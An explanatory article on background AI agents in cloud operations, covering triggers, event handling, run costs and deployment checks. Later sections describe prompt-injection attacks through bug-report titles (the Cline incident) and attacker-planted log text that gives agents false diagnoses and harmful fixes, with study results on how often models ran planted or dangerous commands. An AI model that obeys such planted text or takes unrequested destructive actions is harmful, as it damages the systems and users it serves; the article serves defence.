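# Background AI agents in cloud operations: reliability and oversight

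## What a background operations agent is

A background operations agent, or *background agent*, is an AI agent that stays connected to a company's cloud systems and starts work without a request from a person. Its *trigger* is either a schedule or an event, such as a new software release, an alarm or a jump in spending. The agent reads logs and settings, tries to work out what is wrong, and then either reports to the people in charge or changes something itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, both made such agents generally available in March 2026, so the record of their use is short, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

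### A small web service, from code change to bill

Suppose a library has a web service that lets members renew their loans. The service's program and database run on machines rented from a cloud provider, and two engineers look after it. These engineers are its *operators*, who are responsible for the system and configure any agent they add to it.

One of them wants the page to show each member's borrowing history. She edits the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code repository. Automated tests run, and her colleague reads the change and merges it. In the *deployment* that follows, a chain of scripts builds the new version and releases it to *production*, the copy of the system that members use. If the scripts had released her code before any person examined it, it would have been an *unreviewed change*.

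The machines' settings are also kept in the repository. Files list what the service needs, such as two servers of a certain size, a database and a firewall rule, and a tool creates whatever is listed. Engineers call this *infrastructure as code*. If an engineer doubles a server's size by hand in the provider's control panel and forgets to update the file, the actual settings no longer match the declared ones. This mismatch is called *configuration drift*, and the next deployment may shrink the server again without warning.

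Monitoring software records how long each page takes and how many requests fail. If more than 2% fail for five minutes, a rule sends an alarm to the engineer on duty. Suppose the borrowing history loads far too many records and sets off the alarm at night. The engineer reads the logs, sees that the failures began minutes after the deployment, and picks a *remediation*, an action meant to correct the fault. Restarting the program might relieve the problem for an hour. A *rollback*, which returns the system to its earlier state, removes the bad code. Every such action has a *blast radius*, the set of systems and users that it could harm. A restart interrupts a few renewals, while restoring the database to yesterday's copy would erase a day of loans for everybody. The bill at the end of the month includes the doubled server, which both engineers had forgotten.

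After the code is written, most of the work in this example is monitoring numbers, comparing them, and deciding whether they matter. Vendors now offer agents for all of these tasks.

### A model that calls tools in a loop

An *AI agent* is a language model that calls tools in a loop. On its own, the model only produces text. A surrounding program sends it a task, some instructions and a list of tools, such as one that reads a service's logs and one that restarts a server. The model replies with either a final answer or the name of a tool and the inputs for it. If it names a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or steps. Nobody writes the sequence of steps beforehand, because each step depends on the result of the last one. What the agent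 can do to the outside world depends on which tools the program offers and whose permissions it uses to run them.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Its documentation describes a loop for operations work in which the agent diagnoses the problem, identifies an action, checks permissions, executes or proposes the action, and verifies the result. In the documentation's example, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours. It checks the deployment history, finds no recent release, and sees in its notes on past incidents that a restart fixed a similar problem. It proposes a restart, an engineer approves, and memory use falls to 42%.

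That example comes from a manual and is a favorable one. A restart often clears leaked memory without fixing the leak, so the alert may well come back. But the example shows where the agent has discretion. If the history had contained a release at 1:30, when the climb began, the agent should have leaned towards a rollback in response to the same alert.

### Fixed automation, assistants and background agents

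Operations teams automated a great deal before language models, including changes to production made without human approval. Scheduled scripts delete old log files every night, and alert rules page people when a number passes a threshold. The most capable of the older tools are probably the controllers in Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines. If an engineer declares that three copies of a program should be running, a controller keeps checking how many are running and starts another whenever one stops. But a controller only restores the declared state. If the three copies keep crashing because someone mistyped the database password, it will keep restarting them without fixing the password.

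According to Microsoft, a script runs the same action whatever the context, while an agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another. This flexibility is useful, but it makes an agent's actions harder to predict. An engineer can read a script before it runs and know what it will do, whereas with an agent she can only limit what it is able to do and test how it tends to behave.

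Practitioners disagree about how much of the older tools' rigidity to keep. In TechTarget's June 2026 article *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma*, Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen argues for keeping agents inside deterministic workflows, so that the agent's reasoning directs the work and conventional software validates and executes it. Jim Frey, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, points out in the same article that static rules, which people had to change by hand, partly held back the previous generation of operations tools. In practice, an ordinary alarm rule often starts the agent, and ordinary scripts often carry out what it proposes.

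A background agent also differs from an assistant that answers requests. Microsoft offers both under the name Azure SRE Agent. Its *azure sre agent* page lists a preview, announced in November 2026, that lets a developer open a session from an app's control panel and ask, for instance, why the latest version failed to start. Before it reads anything, the agent lists what it plans to read and asks for approval. If something is unclear, it asks a follow-up question. It cannot change any resource, and the system deletes its isolated workspace when the session ends. From there, the developer can deploy the full agent, which builds up lasting context and, according to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent*, runs analysis "even when nobody is asking questions".

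An agent started by an alarm gets less context than one working in a session with a developer. The developer can tell the agent that a sale is on and traffic should be high, or that another team is moving the database this week. An alarm includes only a name, a number and a time, so the agent has to get the rest from instructions that someone wrote weeks earlier and from whatever it finds.

A background operations agent can work without anyone watching. Its follow-up questions may go unanswered for hours, so the operator must decide in advance whether it has to wait for approval before acting (*review mode*) or may act and report afterwards (*autonomous mode*). Each period of work, from trigger to finish, is a *run*. The notes kept from one run to the next are the *agent memory*, and a wrong conclusion stored there in March can affect a diagnosis in June.

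Vendors often call these agents always-on. Swami Sivasubramanian, an AWS vice president quoted in Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026), contrasts assistants that help with individual tasks with agents that "operate continuously until they achieve their objectives". The agent's configuration, permissions and memory persist between runs, but the model need not compute anything during that time. AWS bills by the second for the time its agent spends on tasks.

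The same product can also work in either way, and the AWS release announcement includes examples of both. At Granola, a note-taking company, alarms start investigations automatically, which is background operation in the full sense. At Zenchef, a restaurant software company, the team pasted a problem into the agent and got a cause back in 20 to 30 minutes. That is a good result for an assistant, but it is little evidence of how the agent performs when no person has described the problem to it.

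### The products

AWS (2025) released DevOps Agent as a free preview in a single region in December 2025, and promised that it would start investigating as soon as an alert came in. The agent became generally available on 30 March 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, the change log for the product's manual. At that stage it mainly gave advice. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a typical case from that summer, in which an alarm starts the agent. The agent then reads firewall logs, routing tables and recent configuration changes, names a cause and presents a plan for people to review.

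In a year, the product went from advising to acting with permission. Custom agents, which customers define for their own tasks, appeared in the manual on 12 June. Directed actions, which the agent carries out on connected systems when an operator asks, followed on 25 August, and event triggers for custom agents followed on 14 September. On 2 December, AWS added plans that the agent can execute one stage at a time and a preview of a specialist agent for cloud spending. By then DevOps Agent had become AWS Ops Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* describes AWS Ops Agent as the next evolution of DevOps Agent, and the product's own page has "formerly DevOps Agent" in the heading. AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve" for mitigation plans and actions requested in chat.

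Azure SRE Agent has been able to act since its general release on 10 March 2026, the date of the post *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026). Customers choose how much it does, from recommending actions to executing them. A new agent has read-only access until its operator grants more, but incident plans and scheduled tasks run in autonomous mode by default. At release, Microsoft reported more than 1,300 of these agents working on its own services and over 35,000 incidents mitigated. It did not report how many fixes an engineer had approved and how many the agent had made alone, a breakdown one would want when judging autonomy.

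Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, came to the same idea from programming. *Build agents that run automatically* (Ma, 2026) announced Cursor Automations on 5 March. These agents start on a schedule or in response to events such as a merged pull request or an incident alert, and they work mostly on the repository. One that Cursor uses itself responds to an incident by searching the logs and recent code changes, then opens a pull request with a proposed fix for a person to accept or reject. Another grades each new pull request by risk and approves the low-risk ones. Approving a pull request doesn't directly change a server, but it is still an action, and it can replace human review.

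GitHub's "Continuous AI" is often mentioned alongside background agents, but it is a label rather than a product. *Continuous AI*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, introduces the term for any automated use of AI in software collaboration, on any platform, by analogy with continuous integration and deployment. GitHub Next has archived the project and points readers to GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool for writing such automations in plain language. The group says Continuous AI more often means scripted workflows under human oversight than fully autonomous agents.

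### How much autonomy organisations grant

Organisations may not allow agents to do everything these products permit, and the evidence on what they do allow comes mostly from surveys. The earliest, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), is an academic study of deployed agents in many fields that predates the products' general releases. It found that 68% of agents execute at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and describes this as a deliberate trade of capability for control.

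TechTarget reports a May 2026 survey by Omdia, which belongs to TechTarget's parent company. Of the 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals surveyed in North America, 81% named IT operations as an area where they were "using, piloting or planning to use" AI agents. This figure combines teams that already run agents in production with teams that only plan to, and it doesn't show how autonomous the agents are.

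Bob Laliberte of theCube Research got closer to that question, though only for decisions about computer networks. Of the 330 IT professionals he surveyed, 1.2% used AI only for alerts, 10% used it only for recommendations, 60% had recommendations plus automation that a person triggers, and 28.5% had autonomous actions. Laliberte said the answers in earlier years had usually been 20% alerts, 60% recommendations and 20% autonomous actions. The share with autonomous actions has risen modestly, and the larger shift is towards software preparing changes that a person then triggers. TechTarget gives the answer categories but not the wording of the survey question. It does quote another question, "What is the biggest barrier to adopting agentic AI for autonomous actions", to which the top answer, at 59.7%, was "Trust or time to validate and be comfortable with the technology". That answer combines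 people who doubt the agents with people who haven't yet had time to test them.

These findings are self-reported. Neither survey counted agents or the changes they made, and a respondent at a large company may not know what another team's agent is allowed to do.

Later surveys suggest that using agents for diagnosis has spread faster than giving them permission to act. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why a system broke. Writing new code ranked last among the tasks they give agents, and about a quarter never use agents for it.

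The most direct figures on production changes come from the news site VentureBeat. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that 27% of 140 respondents in August already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human validation, while 35% ruled this out for the foreseeable future. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% allowed such changes or were building towards them within a year, down from 75% in July.

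A fall of 19 points in a month is hard to trust. The August figure comes from fewer than 120 people, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and this one was self-selected. Plumb notes that August's respondents included more people with the final say on AI purchases, and reports that the share within that group alone fell from 88% to 61%. That comparison accounts for seniority, but the July and August respondents were still separate groups of volunteers, who may have differed in ways that no one asked about.

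## How events start a run without a human request

Suppose the library's engineers add a background agent, and the borrowing-history page starts to fail at night. Several pieces of ordinary software run between the page's failure and the agent's first look at a log. They determine whether the agent starts, how often, and whose text it reads first.

### From the alarm to standby

When the alarm goes off, the monitoring software has to notify the agent, usually through a *webhook*, a web address to which one program sends a message whenever something happens. This can take several steps. AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, describes a setup in which a rule detects the alarm and calls a small function, which creates a task for the AWS agent.

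The message is a short structured record. In the format AWS publishes, it contains an incident ID, an action (created, updated, closed or resolved), a priority and a title. It can also include a description, a time and the original alarm data. The sender signs it by computing a code from the message, the time and a secret that only the sender and receiver know. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A valid signature identifies the system that sent the message but not the author of its text, who may be a stranger if the text comes from a bug report or an error log.

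A filter then accepts or drops the event. The filter is optional in AWS's event triggers for custom agents, which date from September 2026. According to AWS's *What's new*, an expression in JMESPath, a query language for structured data, controls which events run the agent and what part of the message it receives. For the library, the expression `action == 'created' && priority == 'HIGH'` would start a run when a serious incident opens and drop the later updates. If the filter also passed only the incident ID and the service's name to the agent, the opening prompt would not include a stranger's text, although the agent could still read it in the logs.

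AWS has a simpler filter for agents that review code. In *TriggerFilterGroup*, an operator can require that a pull request is ready for review and targets a certain branch, and the review starts only if every condition holds. Such filters are worth testing with events they should drop. In May 2026, a user of Moveworks, a platform for workplace agents, reported in *Issue with Webhook Event Filter* (2026) that a filter meant for pull requests awaiting review was letting through all pull requests, including closed ones.

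Once the filter accepts the event, the platform prepares a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the agent can run code without affecting the real service. AWS runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine that serves a single investigation. Calls from the sandbox to AWS pass through a proxy that permits only read operations.

The platform then assembles the prompt from the operator's standing instructions, perhaps some notes from memory, and the event data. According to *Automations*, part of the manual for the coding agent Devin, the system automatically appends the event's contents to the prompt and truncates webhook messages over 200 KB. An alarm with a very long log attached may therefore reach the model with its end missing.

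The agent then starts its loop of model and tool calls. An operator can interrupt the loop, but cancelling a run of an AWS custom agent may not stop tool calls already in progress, so a restart the agent has begun may still go ahead. When the agent finishes, it posts its findings to a ticket or chat channel and goes idle.

Products differ in how much state an agent keeps between runs. Smith, an engineer at Resolve AI, which sells operations agents, describes in *Run your daily engineering tasks in prod with agents* an agent that wakes on a schedule, a trigger or a direct message and keeps track of why it woke. Its tasks, memory and intermediate files stay in a sandboxed file system while it is on standby, and it resumes where it left off. With Devin, an event can start a new session or send a message to an existing one. A persistent session saves the agent from rebuilding its understanding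 of the system every time, but it also carries over half-finished work and mistaken assumptions.

### Events, schedules and polling

Devin's triggers give a fair idea of what can start an agent today. Messages and emoji reactions in the chat program Slack can start a session, and so can comments, pull requests, pushes and test results on GitHub. Ticket changes in the issue tracker Linear, schedules, and webhooks from any other system can also start one. One automation can have several triggers, any of which can start it.

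An event trigger starts the agent within moments of the event and costs nothing when no events occur, but it works only if the event message arrives. A schedule starts the agent at a set time whether or not anything has happened, which suits a morning report or a weekly search for outdated packages. With *polling*, the agent checks at a fixed interval whether anything has changed. AWS's *Executing custom agents* documents both, with expressions such as "every weekday at 9:00" and "every 30 minutes".

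Polling every 30 minutes means 48 runs a day, most of which will find nothing, and an average wait of 15 minutes before the agent notices a fault. It costs less to have an ordinary script do the polling and start the model only when a number has changed. Despite the delay, polling is robust because each check reads the actual state of the system. It will eventually find a fault that persists, even if every alarm message is lost, but it will miss one that appears and clears between two checks.

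Many useful arrangements combine these types. Resolve AI's own deployment monitor starts when a release goes out, reads the changes, and runs checks five and fifteen minutes later. *Automations*, the monitoring company Datadog's manual for its coding agent, describes a trigger that combines a type of finding with a schedule and a *lookback window*, the period of past findings to include. In its example, a team deploys on Wednesdays and has the agent run on Thursdays with a 24-hour lookback window.

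### Duplicate, late and missing events

Webhook senders often repeat a message if they don't get a prompt acknowledgement, so a single alarm can start two runs. The usual remedy is a *deduplication key*, a value that is identical in every copy of the same event. The receiver stores the key before it starts the agent and ignores later messages with the same key. For the library, the incident ID plus the action would be enough for openings and closings. The ID alone wouldn't work, because the messages that open and resolve an incident share the same ID. Limiting the agent to one run at a time stops duplicates from running in parallel but doesn't remove them, according to advice Steitz received on a support forum for the workflow tool Prefect.

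A key also fails when one fault sets off many alarms, each with its own ID. If the library's database stops, the renewal, search and login pages may all raise alarms within a minute. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes a triage stage in which a model compares each new incident with the investigations active in a window of typically 20 minutes. Based on the components involved, the region and the timing, the model either starts a new investigation or links the incident to a running one. If it links a separate fault by mistake, that fault gets no investigation of its own until somebody notices and unlinks it.

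Late events are more dangerous if the agent can act. Optimizely's *Workflow agent triggers*, which covers agents in a different kind of business software, describes one cause of delay. A run started by a webhook or schedule gives way to runs that a person is waiting for, then tries again later. Suppose the library's alarm goes off at 2:00, the engineer rolls back the bad release at 2:10, and the agent starts at 2:40. If the agent acts on the alarm alone, it may roll back again and take the service one version too far back. The receiver should compare each event's time with the current time and drop events that are too old. The agent should also reread the current state immediately before it changes anything.

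When an event goes missing, no run starts, so there is no failed run to investigate. AWS re:Post's *How to resolve 400 Bad Request when sending Grafana alert webhooks* describes one cause, a format mismatch. The monitoring tool Grafana sent alerts in its default format, and the AWS agent's webhook rejected them. A test message from the command line had worked, so an operator could easily have thought the connection was sound. A scheduled sweep with a lookback window catches most such losses. If the sweep runs every hour and looks back two hours, one failed sweep leaves no gap, and deduplication keys stop the agent from handling the same finding twice.

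### Conflicting runs and outdated instructions

Two runs that make sense separately can also cause harm together. For example, an alarm might start an agent that adds a server because the library's pages are slow, while a cost check starts another agent that removes a server because the bill has grown. Each agent then treats the other's change as a new problem.

The standard remedy is a *lock*. Before changing a resource, a run claims it in a shared record, and any other run must wait or give up. The claim needs a time limit so that a crashed run doesn't block the resource indefinitely. A run that has waited should read the resource's state again, since the previous holder has probably changed it. Each of AWS's custom agents can run only one invocation at a time, which is a limited form of locking, but two different agents, or an agent and an engineer, can still make conflicting changes to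 the same server.

An instruction can become harmful even when events arrive correctly. Suppose that in March an operator writes a sound instruction, "if memory use passes 90%, restart the renewal service". In June the team moves the members' loan queue into that service's memory, so every restart the agent performs now loses the queue. An expiry date on each instruction would force someone to reread it, but few of these products seem to set one by default. Devin's one-time schedule disables itself after it fires, but its recurring automations have no comparable end. AWS operators can pause a trigger by hand. Teams that want expiry dates will mostly have to add them, along with a warning before the date, because a check that expires unnoticed leaves the same gap as a missing event.

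### What runs cost, and what a loop does to the bill

GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice* gives a rare public figure for the running cost of a background agent. In one experiment, an agent wrote more than 1,400 tests over 45 days, in small daily pull requests, for about $80 in model use, or about $1.80 a day. If the agent ran once a day, $2 is a reasonable rough estimate per run, though a long investigation of a large system could cost many times more. The figure excludes the time developers spent reviewing the pull requests.

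Take a company whose systems produce 200 events a day, of which the filter accepts one in ten, and add an hourly scheduled check:

runs per day = 200 × 0.1 + 24 = 44

At $2 each, these runs cost $88 a day, or $2,640 in a 30-day month. The filter has the largest effect on the total. Without it, the agent would run 224 times a day and cost $448 a day.

An agent's own work can also produce events. For example, the agent opens a pull request, a colleague merges it, and the merge starts another run. In that run, the agent reads the merged files, finds something else to improve and opens another pull request. If each run causes an average of *r* further runs and *r* is below 1, the chains eventually end, and the total number of runs is the original number divided by (1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.5, the 44 runs become 88 and the bill doubles, which a busy team might attribute to growth.

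If each run causes exactly one more (*r* = 1), the chain never ends. With ten-minute runs, a single chain adds 144 runs and $288 a day. When *r* is above 1, the number of runs grows exponentially. If every run causes two more, one event leads to 127 runs within an hour and 8,191 within two, costing over $16,000. A platform's limits on simultaneous runs would probably curb this growth before then. A loop is also far slower if a person must merge each change than if the agent pushes code directly.

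Even a careful operator can set up an automation that triggers itself repeatedly. Devin's manual suggests one that responds to a failed test by fixing the code and pushing the fix to the same branch. The push reruns the tests, and if the fix was wrong, the new failure starts another session.

A filter can prevent some of these loops by ignoring events that the agent caused. This is easy with the AWS agent's own notices, such as "Investigation Failed", because they always list `aws.aidevops` as their source. Code changes are harder to recognize. Datadog lets administrators choose whether pull requests appear under the bot's name or the name of the person whose session produced them. If they choose the person's name, a filter that looks for the bot's name will let the agent's changes through. Two agents can also keep triggering each other even if each correctly ignores its own events. And an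 agent that ignores all of its own changes won't start a run when one of them breaks something. For the test-fixing agent, it makes more sense to count attempts and call a person after the second or third.

A rate limit restricts a loop even if nobody foresaw it. Devin's manual gives the example of at most ten invocations an hour, which would limit the worst case above to 240 runs and $480 a day. Devin can also cap the computing budget of each session. Both settings are optional, and an automation without them runs with no limit. Datadog can cap the number of sessions in a period, such as five a week. A rate limit caps the bill but doesn't fix the loop. Once the loop has used up the hour's ten runs, a real alarm in that hour won't start a run, so reaching the limit should alert somebody.

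### When the event contains someone else's instructions

The event that starts a run may contain text written by an outsider, such as a bug report, a comment on a pull request or a line in a log. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text where a model will read it, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. An ordinary script written with the usual precautions can copy a bug report's title into a database without treating it as an instruction. A language model, however, receives the operator's instructions and the outsider's text in the same stream of text. It has to determine from the content which to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

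A background agent makes this easier for the attacker, who can often start the run as well as supply the text the agent reads. Opening an issue may be enough. Devin's GitHub automations respond only to private repositories by default because, according to Devin's manual, anyone on the internet can comment on a public one.

The best-documented case is that of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool that had reached five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, that gave a first response to every new issue in their public repository. The system copied the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent had permission to run shell commands, so a suitably worded title could make it install a stranger's code. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), written by the security researcher who reported the flaw, gives the fullest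 account. The agent installed the code in every test the researcher ran on their own copy of the repository.

The agent had narrow GitHub permissions, but its environment shared stored files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. Code running in that environment could tamper with those files and, through them, reach the credentials used to publish Cline.

adnanthekhan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, got no answer after several more attempts, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and set about replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. A corrected version followed about eight hours later. According to the AI Incident Database's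 *Cline CLI* entry, Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, so the damage was small compared with what the same access allowed.

adnanthekhan found signs of tampering in the nightly builds from 31 January onwards and considered the issue agent the intruder's most obvious route in, but couldn't confirm it. The tests do show that anyone with a GitHub account could have used that route for seven weeks. The agent didn't need a shell to sort bug reports, and adnanthekhan's main recommendation was to remove its shell access.

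### Manipulated telemetry

An operations agent works from *telemetry*, meaning the logs, measurements and request records that a system produces about itself, so it may read text written by strangers even if it never reads a bug report. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider's logs faithfully record file names, request parameters and browser descriptions, and the person making the request can choose all of these.

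Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe their paper, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, as the first security analysis of such agents ("AIOps" stands for AI for IT operations). In their attack, an outsider with no account or special access sends faulty requests to a public website so that error messages containing the attacker's text end up in the logs. More faulty requests then push the error count past the alarm threshold, which starts the agent. The planted text gives the agent a plausible but false explanation of the errors instead of an order, along with a "fix" that weakens the system, such as going back to a software version with a known security hole.

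Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three demonstration applications with two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's fix, so in review mode an engineer could still have refused it. But the engineer might not have recognized the diagnosis as false. In one example, the agent made it more convincing by looking up the web server's real version number and adding it. An agent that ran on a schedule, without any alarm, gave results consistent with the rest.

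For comparison, the researchers tried ten standard injection phrases that openly tell a model to drop its task, in the setting where their own attack had worked best. None succeeded, and in about half the trials the agent recognized the text as malicious. The models had evidently learned to resist blunt commands but not a false lead that fitted their task.

Both models are now old, and a newer test found large differences between models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 attacks in cloud logs and similar records and gave each one to eight models five times in April 2026. The models had tools for running commands, but the test intercepted the commands. When the prompt allowed the agent to fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0%.

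The zero is weak evidence of safety. Sonnet ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text was probably affecting it. Opus ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials and 18% of the harmless ones, which suggests a general tendency to act rather than an effect of the attack. Llama ran them in 44% of the harmless trials, and an agent like that is unsafe to leave unsupervised with production permissions even if nobody attacks it.

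Shah also found that adding an instruction not to execute any fixes cut the rate at which most models ran the planted command to zero or nearly zero, but Llama still ran it in 30% of trials. Of the commercial filters that scan text for injections, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks, Google's caught none, and Amazon's doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. The filters recognized the same attacks once Shah removed the surrounding log format. Pasquini and colleagues also found that their attack consistently evaded the detectors they tried.

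Pasquini and colleagues got a much better result by removing the outsider's words. Their defence, AIOpsShield, first sends a unique marker through every public input of an application and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker turns up, so the defence replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels before the agent reads them. For example, a long false explanation in the username field becomes "User#12". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded, and they report no practical loss in the agent's ability to diagnose faults.

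The defence depends on finding every such field in advance. A new feature can add one, and the defence may miss unstructured log entries. It also doesn't protect against text that reaches the agent another way, such as through a compromised tool or a false conclusion already stored in its memory.

That defence could not have protected Cline either. A log analyst can work without the text in a username field, but an agent that answers bug reports has to read what strangers write, so its security depends on what it can do afterwards. Shah recommends read-only tools where those are enough, human confirmation before any change to infrastructure, and a separate program that checks each proposed command.

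## How an agent checks a new deployment

New releases are a common cause of faults, and an agent that starts when one goes out can read exactly what changed. Suppose the library's engineers rewrite the query behind the borrowing-history page to find loans by card number instead of internal member number. On a test copy with a few thousand loans, the page loads at once. The production table holds four million loans and has no *index* (a sorted list for finding rows quickly) on card numbers, so the database will have to read the whole table for every request.

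### One changed query, step by step

Resolve AI's deployment monitor checks each release after five and fifteen minutes. It builds its list of things to watch from the change itself. Smith gives the example of a changed database query, which an engineer would otherwise have to know to watch. The following example shows roughly how this would work for the library, using invented numbers.

The agent first reads the *diff*, the list of lines that the release adds and removes, and sees that one query now searches by card number. It then looks for other services that the change could harm. Only the borrowing-history page runs this query, but the renewal, search and login pages use the same database, so the query will slow them all if it keeps the database busy. The agent can find these links in a stored map of service dependencies or work them out from the code.

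Next, the agent chooses what to measure. For this change, it would measure the query's duration, the number of rows the query reads, the database's processor load, and the response times and failures of all four pages. The row count is probably the most useful, because it jumps from a few dozen to four million on the first request, even if the library is quiet and nobody has noticed a delay.

Each measurement also needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare it with. The same hour on the same weekday in an earlier week is usually a better baseline than the ten minutes before the release, though those ten minutes are the easiest choice. If the release goes out at 8:55 and the library opens at 9:00, everything will look worse than it did in those ten minutes.

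The check after five minutes catches crashes and gross slowdowns. It is less reliable for small changes because a freshly started program often runs slowly until it has stored some frequently used data, and because few requests arrive in that time. If the page gets 20 requests a minute and 1% normally fail, the agent sees 100 requests in five minutes and expects one failure, but it would see three or more by chance about 8% of the time. If the true failure rate has risen to 3%, the check after fifteen minutes should find about nine failures in 300 requests. At the normal 1% rate, nine or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 200 such checks.

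The first check is enough in this case. The query takes 6 seconds instead of 0.02, and the database's processor is at 95%. The agent posts these numbers and the changed line to the engineers' chat channel and, if its operator has set it up to, proposes a rollback. AWS lists a similar case for its own agent, in which new code uses a database so inefficiently that the database starts rejecting requests. The agent may then recommend rolling the code back. The library's rollback is simple because the release changed only how the program reads the table. If it had also changed the table's structure, the old code might no longer work.

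### Fixed health checks and canary releases

A fixed health check would probably have passed this release. Typically, a script requests a page every few seconds and checks for a success code, which the page still returns even if it takes six seconds to load. AWS re:Post's *It passed every check and still broke production* (2026) describes a composite case from banking in which the application, the machine and the database were each healthy, but every request timed out because the connection between them was faulty.

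Fixed checks are still worth having. They take almost no resources to run and produce the same result every time, so a team can let them stop a release without human approval. The library's engineers could also catch this fault without an agent by adding the query's duration to their fixed checks, but they would have to think of it before the release and do the same for every other query they change.

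In a *canary release*, a small share of requests goes to the new version first while the rest still go to the old one. If the library sends 5% of requests to the new version, a fault in the new code affects few members, and the engineers can compare the two versions over the same period. A rush at opening time affects both versions, so the engineers don't need last week's figures as a baseline.

The method works less well for a small service or a shared resource. At 20 requests a minute, 5% is one request a minute, so the canary takes five hours to collect the 300 requests that the full release collected in fifteen minutes. The slow query also adds load to the database that both versions use, so members on the old version get slower pages too, and the comparison understates the harm.

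Canary deployments also miss some faults at companies with plenty of traffic. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Meta submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Each change goes through automated testing, code review and canary deployment, but about two in a thousand still cause an outage.

An agent can work with a canary by choosing what to compare between the two versions. AWS describes an add-on for its agent that checks whether a high-risk change has a *feature flag* and recommends one if it is missing. A feature flag is a switch that turns new code on or off without another release, and many also let a team turn the code on for a few users first.

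### Checks before release

An agent could have found the missing index before anyone released the code. In June 2026, AWS previewed a pre-release check called release readiness review, which it now calls Code Change Risk Analysis.

The review uses the proposed change, any standards the operator has written in plain English, and a map of how the company's repositories depend on one another. Building that map takes one to two hours, according to AWS's *Release management*. The current version also uses what the agent has learned about production. AWS says it checks whether a change will break alarms or data flows, and whether an access policy will stop the new code from working. For example, if the library's alarm counts errors under one name and a release renames them, the alarm will stop going off even if the errors continue.

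For each branch of the code, the operator chooses whether the agent only reads the change or also builds and runs it in an isolated environment. The agent's report gives one of five recommendations, which AWS listed in September as BLOCK, Deploy with Caution, Standard Deployment, Request Permissions and Insufficient Data. Insufficient Data is a sensible option because a reviewer that must always approve or block will sometimes approve a change it couldn't assess. A BLOCK prevents a merge only if the team has made the review a required check in its repository.

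AWS claims "deterministic proofs" for the part of the review that checks whether an infrastructure change gives an application more permissions than it needs. An access policy is a formal statement of who may do what to which resource, so a program can analyze every request the policy would allow, including requests nobody has made, and reach the same answer each time. In June this part covered only CloudFormation, AWS's format for infrastructure as code, and did not cover permissions inside a Kubernetes cluster. A proof also needs a limit on permissions to check the policy against. If that limit is too generous, an overly broad policy will pass.

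The rest of the review depends largely on a model's judgment. For example, the model judges whether a change meets a standard written in English, which other services it might break and how large its blast radius is. Test runs depend only partly on judgment, since the program either builds or doesn't, but the agent decides what to try once it is running.

The operator's own standards matter as much as either method. In an example on AWS re:Post, a pull request switches a server to an unapproved system image and adds a role that allows any action on any resource. The team's standards rank the image as Blocking and the role as only a Warning, so the review recommends BLOCK because of the image. The role is surely more dangerous, but it would not have triggered a block on its own.

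Reading the library's query might work better than running it. A model given the query and the table's definition could well detect the missing index, while a test run on a few thousand loans would finish quickly and look fine. AWS re:Post lists capacity under peak load among the things the review does not cover.

### Grafana's Watchers

A check tied to a release ends soon after the release. Grafana Labs offers a continuous version called Watchers, which has been in public preview since 29 July 2026. *Introducing Assistant Watchers* (Grafana Labs, 2026) recommends them when an operator knows what healthy behaviour looks like but can't list every possible failure.

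The operator describes the service in ordinary language and might mention that brief error spikes are normal during deployments. In a step called calibration, the agent turns this description into specific queries, sets a threshold for each and learns a baseline. Grafana Labs' *Use Watchers* adds that calibration lists coverage gaps, which are signals implied by the operator's goal but missing from the available data. The agent then runs on a schedule, such as every ten minutes, and each run ends in one of three verdicts: All clear, Flagged or Escalated.

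By default, if a watcher runs more often than hourly and all its signals are clean, the system records the result without having a language model review it. The model still does a full review at least once an hour. Skipping the other reviews saves money, but a fault that crosses no threshold may go undetected until the next full review.

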